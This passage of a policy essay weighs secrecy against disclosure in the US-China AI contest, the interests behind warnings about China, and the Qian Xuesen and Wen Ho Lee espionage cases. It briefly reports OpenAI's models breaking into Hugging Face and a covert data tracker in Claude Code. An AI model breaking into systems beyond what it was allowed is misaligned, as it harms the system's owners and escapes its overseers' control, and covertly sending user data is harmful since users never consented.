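| Abilities of unreleased models | Moderate, since they show what is worth stealing | High |

The last row is the hardest to settle. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *2028* cites a Chinese security analyst who compared the model to an automatic Gatling gun and said that China was still sharpening its swords. Publicity about such a model can alarm a rival and help its spies work out what to look for. But The Cipher Brief foresees that without disclosure, Chinese hackers will know more about unreleased American models than American officials do. A confidential report to the government would solve that problem, but it would not inform voters, customers or other countries.

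Rendall and colleagues argue that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to have a proper public debate about the risks. Secrecy can also make rivals more nervous. Hendrycks and colleagues think some espionage helps to keep the peace, because governments that can see what a rival is building have less reason to attack based on a guess. They advise against building data centres underground partly because rumours of such a project could cause alarm.

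Arnold, who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, replies that companies can protect secrets and allow scrutiny at the same time. He proposes leaving low-risk models unregulated. He wants mandatory transparency and safety evaluations for intermediate models, with enforced secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. He wants the government to treat the riskiest models, and the methods behind them, as state secrets. His essay is less clear about what the public would still learn about the riskiest models, although outside scrutiny matters most for them.

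Recent practice suggests that disclosure and security are compatible. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation. Neither organisation had to release the models' weights. Anthropic criticises Chinese developers because only 3 of the top 13 had published any results of safety evaluations as of 2025. American companies would struggle to justify that criticism if they used the threat from China as a reason to stop publishing their own results.

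Some cases will still be borderline. A report on a break-in may describe a flaw that other companies have not yet fixed, and a safety result may reveal how a company trained its model. Delaying publication briefly or deleting a few details would often be enough to prevent harm, but a company could also do this to hide embarrassing results. Inspectors with access to the secrets could check what it had left out. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, in what they call a speculative idea, that AI systems might eventually inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement. Human inspectors could do something similar now inside American companies, but they would need the right to publish their conclusions, including dissent of the kind the US government left out of its published intelligence on Iraq.

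## Who benefits from the focus on China

Warnings about China can support faster development, more secrecy or a pause, so people with very different goals have reason to repeat them. Critics often treat this as grounds for disbelief. Set out in full, their argument runs as follows:

1. Claims about the danger from China are common in debates about AI policy.
2. Those claims help particular companies, officials or campaigners get what they want.
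3. These people make the claims because the claims help them.
4. The claims are therefore exaggerated.

Speeches, submissions and advertisements can show whether such claims are common. To show that a claim helps somebody, critics have to match it to a particular policy, because the same claim can help a company in one way and cost it money in another. A warning that China is catching up is an argument against new rules, while a warning that Chinese spies could copy a model's weights is an argument for rules on security, vetting and access, which AI companies would have to pay for. The companies therefore have a clearer interest in warnings about China catching up than in warnings about theft.

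It is harder to show that people make a claim because it helps them. That requires evidence of what they would otherwise have said, such as payments for a particular message, or a policy demand that predates the event supposedly justifying it. People may also hold a belief before they benefit from it. Someone who fears Chinese espionage, for example, may take a job in security for that reason and only then gain a financial stake in the view.

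Even if all this is true, it does not show that the claims are exaggerated, because someone who warns of a threat only to profit from it may still be right. To show exaggeration, critics have to compare the claims with the evidence, as Kaufmann did for Iraq.

### What a motive can show

Motive matters most when nobody else can check a claim, because listeners then have only the speaker's word. Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some threat is serious, which is odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, a warning multiplies those odds by

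*P*(warning | serious) / *P*(warning | not serious),

the chance that this speaker would give the warning if the threat were serious, divided by the chance that they would give it anyway. The figures below are hypothetical, and assume that each speaker either warns or reassures.

| Speaker | Warns if the threat is serious | Warns if it is not | Listener's belief after a warning | Listener's belief after reassurance |
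|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested analyst | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Seller of protection | 95% | 85% | 22% | 8% |

The seller's warning raises the listener's belief that the threat is real only from 20% to 22%, so the listener can mostly ignore it. The warning would lower that belief only if the seller were more likely to warn about false threats than about real ones. Reassurance from the seller is much more informative, which is why FireEye's report of fewer Chinese intrusions deserved attention.

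The motive behind a claim about a threat hardly matters once other people can check the evidence. The technical details that American agencies published about Volt Typhoon would be just as useful to defenders even if the agencies had released them to get a bigger budget.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

In early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the White House science office invited proposals for a national AI plan. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs replied on 13 March with five sets of proposals and invoked China in support of all of them (Lehane, 2025). Three of the five would have directly reduced OpenAI's legal risks or the competition it faced.

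| Request | Argument about China |
|---|---|
| Federal protection from state AI laws for companies that join a voluntary partnership | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones |
| A copyright policy that protects training on copyrighted works as fair use | Chinese developers will use the works anyway |
| Bans in allied countries on Chinese equipment, and on Chinese models that threaten privacy or security | The Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models or hand over users' data |

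The argument about state laws is plausible, but Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills without estimating how much any of them would slow OpenAI down. He went further on copyright, writing that without fair use "the race for AI is effectively over". American companies could still buy licences or use other data, which would cost them money and perhaps time but would hardly end the race. He also called DeepSeek "state-controlled", but the only evidence he offered was its duties under Chinese law.

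Lehane wrote little about theft in the letter. He mentioned stolen weights and chip designs, and asked the government to share classified intelligence about threats. But he wrote that controls on model weights, "if any", should leave room to promote American models abroad. One would expect this from a company that gains from talk of a race and would have to pay for protection against theft.

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's rise to justify policies they had been lobbying for since before the company was widely known. This is good evidence about their motives, since DeepSeek cannot have been the original reason for those requests, but it is not evidence that the policies were bad or that DeepSeek did not matter.

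Anthropic (2025) sent its proposals a week before OpenAI did and put much more weight on chips and security. It wanted the government to control exports of the H20, which Nvidia had introduced for the Chinese market, and to require anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries that host large data centres. It also wanted to lower the limit of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, that some countries could buy without a licence. It warned that the theft of a single frontier model could badly damage export controls, because the thief would get a model trained on chips it was not allowed to buy.

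The warning about theft has merit, but chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller attributes the tightening of the controls partly to AI companies that want protection from competition. Anthropic also proposed that the government find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. This would make the government a very large customer for Anthropic and its American rivals.

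When an American AI company warns about Chinese models, it sometimes also promotes its own. In written questions after a June 2025 hearing, the House committee on China asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, how urgent the threat from models like R1 was. The questioner added that American models such as Claude consistently refused requests that R1 fulfilled. Clark (2025) answered with the results of Anthropic's own tests of R1. The tests may well have been accurate, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in how Congress viewed a competitor's product.

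### Advertising about China

Political advertising provides the clearest evidence that people promote the China argument for its effect. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relays a WIRED investigation, describes a campaign by the non-profit Build American AI. In the first phase, influencers praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity. In the second, marketing agencies allegedly offered creators thousands of dollars per video to warn that Chinese progress threatened American jobs, privacy and security. The suggested scripts had them mention staying ahead of China while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China.

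Build American AI had about $50 million in cash in August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It has ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited money if it spends the money independently of candidates). Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Leading the Future had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. When the super PAC began in August 2025, it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025).

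One of its affiliates spent about $372,000 airing an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The advertisement praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" but never mentioned AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online campaigns and found that the same network had promoted Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and a Democrat in Utah as someone who had fought MAGA. The network evidently chooses its messages, including the one about China, to suit the audience.

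The opposing network also invokes China. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that wants stronger AI rules. Its affiliates supported Texas candidates including Colin Allred, a Democrat, and Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican. Allred wanted export controls on chips to win the race with China, and federal rules that would leave state laws in place. De La Cruz wanted better security at AI companies. Both networks back candidates who cite China, so exposing one network's motives does little to show whether China is dangerous.

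The money may also go to candidates who already hold these opinions, instead of changing what candidates think. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups try "to elect kindred spirits", not to convert opponents. If he is right, many candidates would have talked about China without the money, although the money affects which of them voters hear.

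Other campaigns against state AI laws use China as an argument. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* describes one run by Taylor Budowich, a former White House official. In 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee warned in *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* that the United States could lose its dominance to China unless Congress prevented a patchwork of state laws.

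The spending has not won much agreement so far. Leading the Future backed losing candidates in most of the competitive midterm races it entered, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision.

### Contractors, security companies and agencies

Defence contractors, security companies and government agencies clearly stand to gain from warnings about spies, but there is less public evidence of their conduct in the AI debate. The Texas Tribune reported that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence contractor Palantir, is among the backers of Leading the Future. His backing links defence money to the argument about an AI race with China, but it doesn't link that money to any particular claim about theft.

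The clearest requests for more government money came from outside the agencies that would receive it, unlike in the missile gap debate, when the US Air Force stood to gain from its own warnings. Anthropic asked for more funds for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, asked Congress to build specialised AI offices with enough resources and influence to counter Chinese theft.

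Whatever Mahmood's motives, his inference that China is stealing needs evidence beyond China's shortages, such as the distillation records. He told the committee that China was short of capital, talent and semiconductors and therefore had to rely increasingly on illegitimate means. Supporters of the race argument often cite China's strength instead. If people treat China's strength as a reason to hurry and its weakness as proof of theft, no finding about Chinese capabilities could reduce the alarm.

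People who sell security do not always exaggerate the threat from China. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes Pukar Hamal, chief executive of SecurityPal AI, as saying that China lacked the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. It also quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who thought it "quite possible" that China had excellent models it was keeping private. Hamal's claim is easier to test because analysts can count chips more easily than they can find a secret model.

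### Nvidia and the sellers

Nvidia has more money at stake than most of those who warn about China. In April 2025 it wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory after the US government began to require licences for sales to China. The following month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "export control was a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). In December Huang met privately with President Trump and Republican senators while the industry lobbied for permission to sell some chips to China (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*).

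Huang has played down the danger that his chips could strengthen China's armed forces. "We don't have to worry about it," he said in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s Huang Says China’s Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips* (2025). He reasoned that the Chinese military would not rely on technology that the United States could cut off. He may be right about long-term supply, but chips already delivered would keep working after a cutoff. Tian (2026), by contrast, says in *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips* that the Chinese military has obtained the chips.

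Huang sounds much like the people who warn about China when he discusses commercial competition. On 1 December 2026 he told congressional investigators that the United States must not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. He argued that restrictions gave Huawei a protected home market in which to grow. Nvidia thus uses the Chinese threat to argue for selling more chips, while Anthropic uses it to argue for ending the sales.

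The November reports that Huang had an affair with a suspected Chinese agent gave his critics a new reason to question his motives. Thorbecke wrote in *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* that his advocacy had lost its value "whether he was wrong or right". Critics make the same mistake when they dismiss warnings about China because of who gives them. The suspicion is unproven, and the effect of export controls on Huawei does not depend on Huang's private life. Mueller takes a similar view of the controls and supports it with verifiable facts, including a $47 billion Chinese fund for the chip industry and Beijing's efforts to discourage Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products.

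### Open models and cheap Chinese ones

Developers who publish their models' weights have little reason to fear theft and could lose a good deal from controls on weights. They may be right that openness helps research, but they are unlikely to make the strongest case for secrecy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that open models encourage research and new businesses. Nvidia gains as open models spread, whoever made the models, because people need chips to run them.

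American companies that build products on inexpensive Chinese models also have an interest in less alarm about Chinese AI, because their costs would rise if Congress decided that the models were unsafe. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two House committees were investigating such companies and had written to Airbnb and to Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Using a Chinese model is not evidence of helping China's government.

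### Beijing's warning about Claude Code

On 8 July 2026 China's industry ministry issued a warning through a vulnerability database it runs, alleging that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a backdoor that could send users' locations and identifying details to remote servers without their consent. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but many developers there use Claude Code anyway. Alibaba had already told its staff to stop using Anthropic's tools from 10 July, a few weeks after Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of distilling Claude.

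Beijing had several possible motives for warning against Claude Code. It was facing accusations over distillation, and MLex's *China cybersecurity unit warns against Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) connected the warning with a wider effort to tighten control over strategic AI technology. An American reader who judged the warning by its source would have ignored it.

Claude Code did covertly send user data, as an independent researcher known as Thereallo had reported. Expert Insights' *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the tracker. Anthropic called it an experiment to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation, and removed it.

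The word "backdoor" was probably too strong. It usually means a hidden way into a system, whereas the reported code sent information out. "Hidden tracking" would have been more accurate. Anthropic's purpose was understandable, but users had no chance to object. American officials would surely have complained if a Chinese company had done the same to American programmers.

### Statements against interest

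When a statement goes against the speaker's interests, those interests are less likely to explain it. If a position changes when the speaker's interests change but the evidence does not, the interests probably influenced it. These tests give mixed results for the main companies and China's ministry.

Lehane conceded that R1 was "at best on par with several US models", which weakened his portrayal of China as about to overtake the United States. But the concession did OpenAI little harm, because it sells some of the models that R1 had failed to beat. Lehane also wanted American companies to be free to learn from copyrighted works, yet in the same letter he accused the Chinese Communist Party of treating violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw". A lawyer could reconcile these positions, since fair use is a legal exception and theft is not, but OpenAI was still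 arguing for broad access to other people's work and strong protection for its own.

Anthropic made larger concessions against its own interests. It wrote that if evidence showed critical risks to national security, the government should require developers "like Anthropic" to test for them. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* later called for transparency standards as well. Such rules would hurt Anthropic less than competitors that do less testing, but they could still delay its products. Anthropic also acknowledged that DeepSeek's model showed no direct national security capabilities, which made its case for tighter controls less dramatic. It has been consistent on chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still opposed selling powerful ones to China in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*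 (2026). This consistency is little evidence of sincerity, because chip controls served Anthropic's interests throughout.

Huang made his main concession after his interests had changed. In his December statement he accepted that not every sale should go ahead and that "national security must set the boundaries". By then Congress was questioning him about possible smuggling by a customer and about his relationship with the suspected agent, so he had good reason to sound cautious. The statement does not contradict his earlier claim about the Chinese military, but the change in emphasis is hard to attribute to new evidence about China. *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called the statement "a clear concession".

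According to Hiru News, Beijing's warning in the ministry's database gave users the choice of uninstalling Claude Code or upgrading to a version without the disputed code. If Beijing had only wanted to drive Anthropic out, it could have left out the upgrade option. Including it makes it more likely that Beijing was at least partly concerned with security.

Some disputes can be resolved without judging motives. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, Huang described Huawei as flourishing after a record year. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output is very low compared with Nvidia's. Both could be right, since Huawei could have a record year and still produce far less than Nvidia. An independent annual count of Huawei's chips would show how quickly it is catching up, but not how much of its growth the controls had caused.

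## Chinese-born scientists under suspicion in US weapons research

A mistaken warning about Chinese theft may make a company lose some money or a few months of research, but it can do much more harm to a scientist. Qian Xuesen, a Shanghai-born rocket engineer and Chinese national, lost his US security clearance in 1950 and left for China five years later. Wen Ho Lee, who worked on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, spent nine months in jail in 1999 and 2000. Lee, a naturalized American citizen of Chinese heritage, was not strictly Chinese-born, because Taiwan was a Japanese colony when he was born there.

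### Qian Xuesen

Qian came to the United States as a student in 1935. At the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) he joined a group nicknamed the "Suicide Squad" because its rocket experiments were so dangerous. In 1943 he and two colleagues drafted the first document to use the name Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the Army gave him the temporary rank of colonel and sent him to Germany to question Wernher von Braun and other rocket engineers. He became a US permanent resident in 1947.

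The Army revoked Qian Xuesen's security clearance on 6 June 1950, less than three weeks before the Korean War began. In the late 1930s he had attended gatherings organised by Sidney Weinbaum, a Caltech chemist, which the FBI considered meetings of a Communist Party unit. The FBI also had a 1938 party document that it said listed him as a member. Qian denied ever joining and refused to testify against Weinbaum, who went to prison for perjury.

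Qian then prepared to travel to China. A packing company told customs officers that some of his papers were marked "Secret" and "Confidential", and immigration officers detained him for two weeks. When officials examined the papers, they found nothing classified. In April 1951 the government ruled that it could deport him, but instead kept him under surveillance and forbade him to leave Los Angeles County without permission, so that his knowledge would go out of date. He sailed for China in September 1955, after a deal that involved American airmen captured in the Korean War.

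Popular accounts often go slightly too far in saying that there was no evidence against Qian Xuesen, because his going to the meetings is some evidence of communist sympathies. It is not evidence of spying, and Iris Chang, who wrote the biography *Thread of the Silkworm*, found none. Whether he ever joined the party is still disputed, and so are his intentions. By most accounts he applied for American citizenship in 1949, but his wife later said that he never did. He told a Navy official in 1950 that he meant to come back after settling family matters in China, and nobody can now tell whether he would have.

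### How the search narrowed to Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 analysts at the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, suspected that China had stolen information about the W-88, a compact American warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. That year someone gave the CIA a secret Chinese document containing design information about American warheads.

The department asked a panel of weapons designers and intelligence analysts to assess the evidence. The panel found that China had obtained some classified information but might have made its advances on its own. In *The Predicate*, Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor who later reviewed the case for the Attorney General, reported that the panel's two-page summary went to the CIA but never reached the FBI. Energy officials instead told the FBI that the loss was much broader, and the FBI spent years "investigating the wrong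 crime". Censors have removed most of the technical detail, so outsiders cannot judge how much the two versions differed.

Another chapter of the review, *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, covers the search for a suspect. One Energy investigator, helped part of the time by an FBI agent, spent two weeks reviewing records at Los Alamos and two weeks at Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California. At Los Alamos they listed 70 employees who had travelled to China, then made a shorter list of those who also had access to the W-88. The list of possible sources shrank at nearly every stage.

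| Stage | What happened | Who or what dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing the FBI, 1995 | Officials overstated the experts' finding | Many people who had only the more limited information |
| Choosing sites | The investigators searched two laboratories | Other weapons sites, the military and contractors |
| Visiting Livermore, April 1996 | A scientist misunderstood a question about dates | Everyone at Livermore |
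| Editing the report | Officials cut the FBI agent's plan for further work | Leads at six sites |
| Final version, May 1996 | Officials removed a third suspect's name without explanation | Everyone except Lee and his wife, Sylvia |

The final report called the couple "the most logical suspects". Two days after receiving it, the FBI opened a full investigation of them and nobody else. A senior FBI agent in Albuquerque later called the report "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be 300 suspects.

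Bellows objected to making Lee the only suspect, but he thought Lee did deserve investigation. Lee had travelled to China twice and met nuclear scientists there. The FBI had also investigated him between 1982 and 1984, after he telephoned a Livermore scientist whom it suspected of passing secrets to China.

### Did investigators choose him because of his ancestry?

The Energy Department investigator's first plan, in June 1995, proposed starting with American citizens "of Chinese heritage", because intelligence agencies believed China preferred to recruit ethnic Chinese. Robert Vrooman, the former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said investigators singled Lee out because of his ethnicity.

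Bellows found no evidence of racial bias. He wrote that nobody carried out that part of the plan, and that the investigators gathered files based on access, travel and contact with Chinese visitors. Of the 20 Livermore employees named in their report, nine were born in the United States and eight in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong, including one child of American diplomatic staff. Gehrke (2001) noted in *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* that Bellows's finding contradicted two other people's assertions.

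Bellows makes a good case that nobody drew up a list of Chinese Americans and picked Lee from it. He is less convincing when he treats the other criteria, travel and contacts, as neutral. People who have relatives in China or speak Chinese are more likely to travel there and to host visitors, so ancestry can affect who ends up on a list of suspects even if nobody filters for it. Travel and contacts are still reasonable leads in a search for a Chinese source. The documents show that the search narrowed too early, but it is uncertain how much Lee's ancestry contributed.

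### What Lee did with restricted files

Lee copied nuclear weapons data from secure computers to an open network and then to portable tapes. Prosecutors said the files included codes for simulating nuclear explosions. He admitted in court that in 1994 he had put a file relating to national defence on a cassette called Tape L, knowing that he was not allowed to have it outside the weapons design division (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2000).

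Lee made another tape in 1997, while he was the FBI's main suspect. The Attorney General's Review Team's *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments* calls it one of the most significant downloads. The FBI could have searched his computer files from 1996 onwards but did not. It also wanted him to keep his access so that he would not notice the investigation. In August 1997 the FBI's director told the Energy Department not to let the case influence its decision about his access, yet he kept it until December 1998. Investigators accused Lee of passing W-88 secrets, which nobody proved, and did not notice that he was copying files.

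His motive remains unclear. He said he had wanted backup copies and had thrown the missing tapes away. FBI agents searched a landfill and did not find them. Prosecutors suggested at one point that he had hoped to impress possible employers abroad, including in Taiwan and Switzerland. When he copied the files, the laboratory had given many of them a handling label less strict than a secret classification. His conduct was still a serious breach, but there is no public evidence that anyone else received the tapes.

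### Fifty-nine counts and one guilty plea

In March 1999 *The New York Times* reported a suspected theft of warhead secrets from Los Alamos. The next day FBI agents interrogated Wen Ho Lee and made what the Attorney General's Review Team called inappropriate and threatening references to electrocution. The laboratory fired him the day after that.

A grand jury indicted him in December on 59 counts: 39 under the Atomic Energy Act, ten for unlawfully obtaining defence information and ten for keeping it (Congressional Record, 2000). The Atomic Energy Act counts carried possible life sentences and alleged that he intended to injure the United States and help a foreign nation. None alleged that he had given information to China. The Congressional Research Service (2000) described his case as a result of the search for Chinese espionage but unrelated to such espionage.

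Judge James Parker refused bail because prosecutors convinced him that releasing Lee would endanger the country. Lee spent all but one hour a week in solitary confinement. By August 2000 an FBI agent had admitted that some of his testimony against Lee was wrong, and Parker was ready to release Lee on strict conditions. Prosecutors still objected and, according to The Nation's *No Defense*, claimed that his release could risk "hundreds of millions of lives".

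On 13 September they agreed to let him go without significant restrictions. In return, Lee promised to answer questions under oath for ten days, six hours a day. He pleaded guilty to the count concerning Tape L, and Parker dismissed the other 58. Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served, while the ordinary range for the offence was 37 to 41 months.

Parker thought 278 days was not an unjust punishment for the offence, but that Lee had served them under "demeaning, unnecessarily punitive conditions". He said the executive branch had led him astray. ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* quotes his apology: "I sincerely apologize to you, Dr. Lee". He also noted that the deal came shortly before the government had to give him many documents. He had already ordered the government to hand over material on racial profiling.

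Prosecutors answered that Lee's sworn cooperation had changed the danger and offered the best chance of learning what had happened to the tapes. This answer is only partly persuasive, because Lee's lawyer had offered on the day of the indictment to have him explain the missing tapes under a polygraph test, although prosecutors said the lawyer later withdrew the offer. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh told senators that the government would probably have won at trial, according to Democracy Now!'s *Wen Ho Lee New York Times*. Parker himself accepted that Lee faced some risk of conviction. The chance of conviction supports prosecuting Lee for mishandling files, but it does not justify the solitary confinement or the rhetoric about the danger he posed.

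The government's treatment of John Deutch makes its severity towards Lee harder to defend. Deutch, a former CIA director, had kept classified files on unsecured home computers. He never went to jail, and President Clinton pardoned him in January 2001. Deutch's files were not nuclear weapons codes, but both men had moved secrets to unsecured computers, and there was no proof that either had passed them on.

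Lee sued the government for leaking private information about him and received a settlement of $1,645,000 in 2006. The government paid $895,000 towards his legal costs and taxes. Five news organisations paid the other $750,000 so that their reporters would not have to reveal their sources. Neither the government nor the news organisations admitted wrongdoing.

In 1999 a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Government Owes Wen Ho Lee an Apology*, argued that the Lee case had cast doubt on the loyalty of every government scientist with a Chinese surname. Some Asian American academics called for a boycott of the weapons laboratories. The original question remained open. The Congressional Research Service reported that by December 2000 the search had moved largely to missile secrets, the Pentagon and its contractors.

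### The Cox Report and its critics

In May 1999, between Lee's dismissal and his indictment, a House committee led by Christopher Cox published a declassified report on Chinese espionage. It claimed that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on US ballistic missiles, and that the thefts had given China design information equal to America's own.

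American intelligence agencies had been more cautious a month earlier. They agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying and that the information had probably sped up its work. But they could not tell how much China owed to espionage and how much to published material, contact with foreign scientists and its own research. China's government called the Cox Report's allegations groundless.

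Scholars at Stanford University, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky and the China specialist Alastair Iain Johnston, published a critique of the committee's report that December. They found important factual errors, unsupported conclusions and inflammatory language. A committee staff member replied with a list of errors he claimed to have found in the critique. The critics were right on the main technical point, because knowing a warhead's design is different from being able to build it, and the committee did not show that China had deployed a copied warhead.

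The committee treated Qian's case carelessly. It presumed the old allegations that he had spied for the People's Republic were true, but produced no evidence. It also said that he had worked on the Titan missile, a programme that began in 1955, five years after he lost his clearance. Presenting unproven allegations as fact is threat inflation, even though the agencies' own assessment confirms that some espionage took place. The errors about Qian do not disprove the committee's other claims.

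### Spies whom investigators did identify

Other cases show the opposite mistake, in which a government trusts someone who is betraying it.

| Person | Origin | What they passed on | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born British physicist | Atomic bomb designs, to the Soviet Union | Decrypted Soviet messages; he confessed in 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Born in New York | Atomic bomb research, to the Soviet Union | Decrypted Soviet messages; he never faced charges |
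| Larry Wu-tai Chin | Born in Beijing, naturalised American | CIA documents, to China over about 30 years | A Chinese defector; a jury convicted him in 1986 |
| Chi Mak | Born in China, naturalised American | Naval technology, intended for China | Surveillance and searches; a jury convicted him in 2007 |

Chi Mak was convicted of export violations and acting as an unregistered agent of China, not of espionage in the narrow legal sense, but the FBI searched his rubbish and found lists of the technology he was supposed to collect. His case and Chin's show that China has recruited Americans of Chinese heritage, as the Energy investigator believed. But this, like Coxon's claim about spies at AI companies, is very little evidence about any one employee.

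Fuchs and Hall worked at Los Alamos during the war, and a search for people born in the Soviet Union would have missed them. Fuchs's communist past was a better clue, and British security officers had heard of it before he joined the bomb project. Political sympathy was a real warning sign in his case, although it was a poor one in Qian's. In all four cases in the table, investigators eventually had evidence connecting a particular person with a foreign government.

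### Why a short list is misleading

Bellows wrote that the Energy Department's inquiry should have been a sieve but became a funnel. Suppose that *n* people could have been the source of a leak, and that the evidence makes one of them *k* times as likely as each of the others. If the source is one of the *n*, the probability that it is this person is

*k*/(*n* + *k* − 1).

If a leak has 300 possible sources, someone 20 times as likely as any other person to be responsible has about a 6% chance of being the source. He is almost certainly innocent, even though he is the most logical suspect. If investigators drop 290 of the others without checking them, the same formula raises his chance to 69%, although nobody has learned anything new about him. The true chance is below 6% if there may have been no leak.

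Ancestry can make this worse. If investigators expect China to recruit ethnic Chinese, they may look hardest at those employees and so find most of the suspicious contacts among them. But investigators can make the same mistake without ethnic suspicion. In the late 1990s the FBI was also looking for a Russian spy and became convinced that he was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who was innocent. The spy was Robert Hanssen, an American-born FBI counterintelligence agent, whom the bureau arrested in 2001.

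If a Chinese rival published a method that an AI company had kept secret, the company could repeat the error by first investigating the Chinese-born staff who knew the method. That would leave other explanations unchecked. The rival might have discovered the method independently, as China may have done with parts of its warhead design, or a contractor or former employee of any nationality might have leaked it.

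### Did the United States give China its missiles?

Critics of ethnic suspicion often cite Qian's case as proof that it backfires. They say the United States expelled a loyal scientist and so gave China its missile programme. Dan Kimball, the Navy official who had tried to keep him in the country, later called forcing him out the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

Qian was important to China's missile programme. In 1956 he became the first director of the Fifth Academy, the military organisation that developed the missiles. He could plan a research programme, train engineers and persuade leaders to fund it, and few other people in China had comparable experience.

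The first missile China built, however, was a copy of a Soviet one. Under an October 1957 agreement, the Soviet Union supplied drawings, advisers and R-2 missiles, which were an improvement on Germany's wartime V-2. The advisers left in August 1960, and the Chinese copy flew that November. China's next missile, the Dongfeng-2, failed its first test in 1962 and succeeded in 1964. In 1966 an improved version carried a nuclear warhead. By then thousands of Chinese engineers were involved, and Qian had been away from secret American research for 16 years.

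The US government expelled Qian Xuesen only after preventing him from leaving for five years. If it had let him go in 1950, he would have reached China sooner and with more current knowledge. He might have stayed in the United States if it had not revoked his clearance, but he was already considering a visit to China, and war between the two countries would have made it harder for him to return.

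China had strong reasons to build missiles, and the Soviet government was willing to help for a time. China would very probably have built them without Qian, though perhaps some years later. American officials made a serious mistake in driving away a talented engineer on weak evidence, which probably sped up a rival's programme. But the claim that they gave China its missiles exaggerates Qian's importance, much as the Cox Report exaggerated what spies had contributed.

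## The China Initiative and what its cases showed

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to find Chinese theft of technology throughout American industry and research. Its scope was wider than that of the investigation that led to Wen Ho Lee, which concerned one leak from the nuclear weapons programme. The Initiative led to the conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, and of several people who had stolen trade secrets. But many of its best-known defendants were professors accused of hiding Chinese connections from the agencies that funded them.

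### From stolen secrets to grant applications

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative with a speech, *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage* (2018). He wanted prosecutors to identify the most important cases of Chinese trade theft, give them enough resources and finish them quickly. He said the Justice Department had charged nobody with spying for China between 2013 and 2016 but had charged three people since the start of 2017, and he concluded that the danger had grown. The number of charges could also have risen because the department had started looking harder.

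In the same speech, Sessions announced an indictment that fitted the programme's stated purpose. Prosecutors accused a Chinese state-owned chipmaker, a Taiwanese company and three people from Taiwan of stealing trade secrets worth up to $8.75 billion from the American memory-chip maker Micron. The Taiwanese company pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. In 2024 a judge acquitted the Chinese company because prosecutors had not proved its part in the theft. As in Linwei Ding's case, prosecutors found it easier to prove theft than the Chinese state's role in it.

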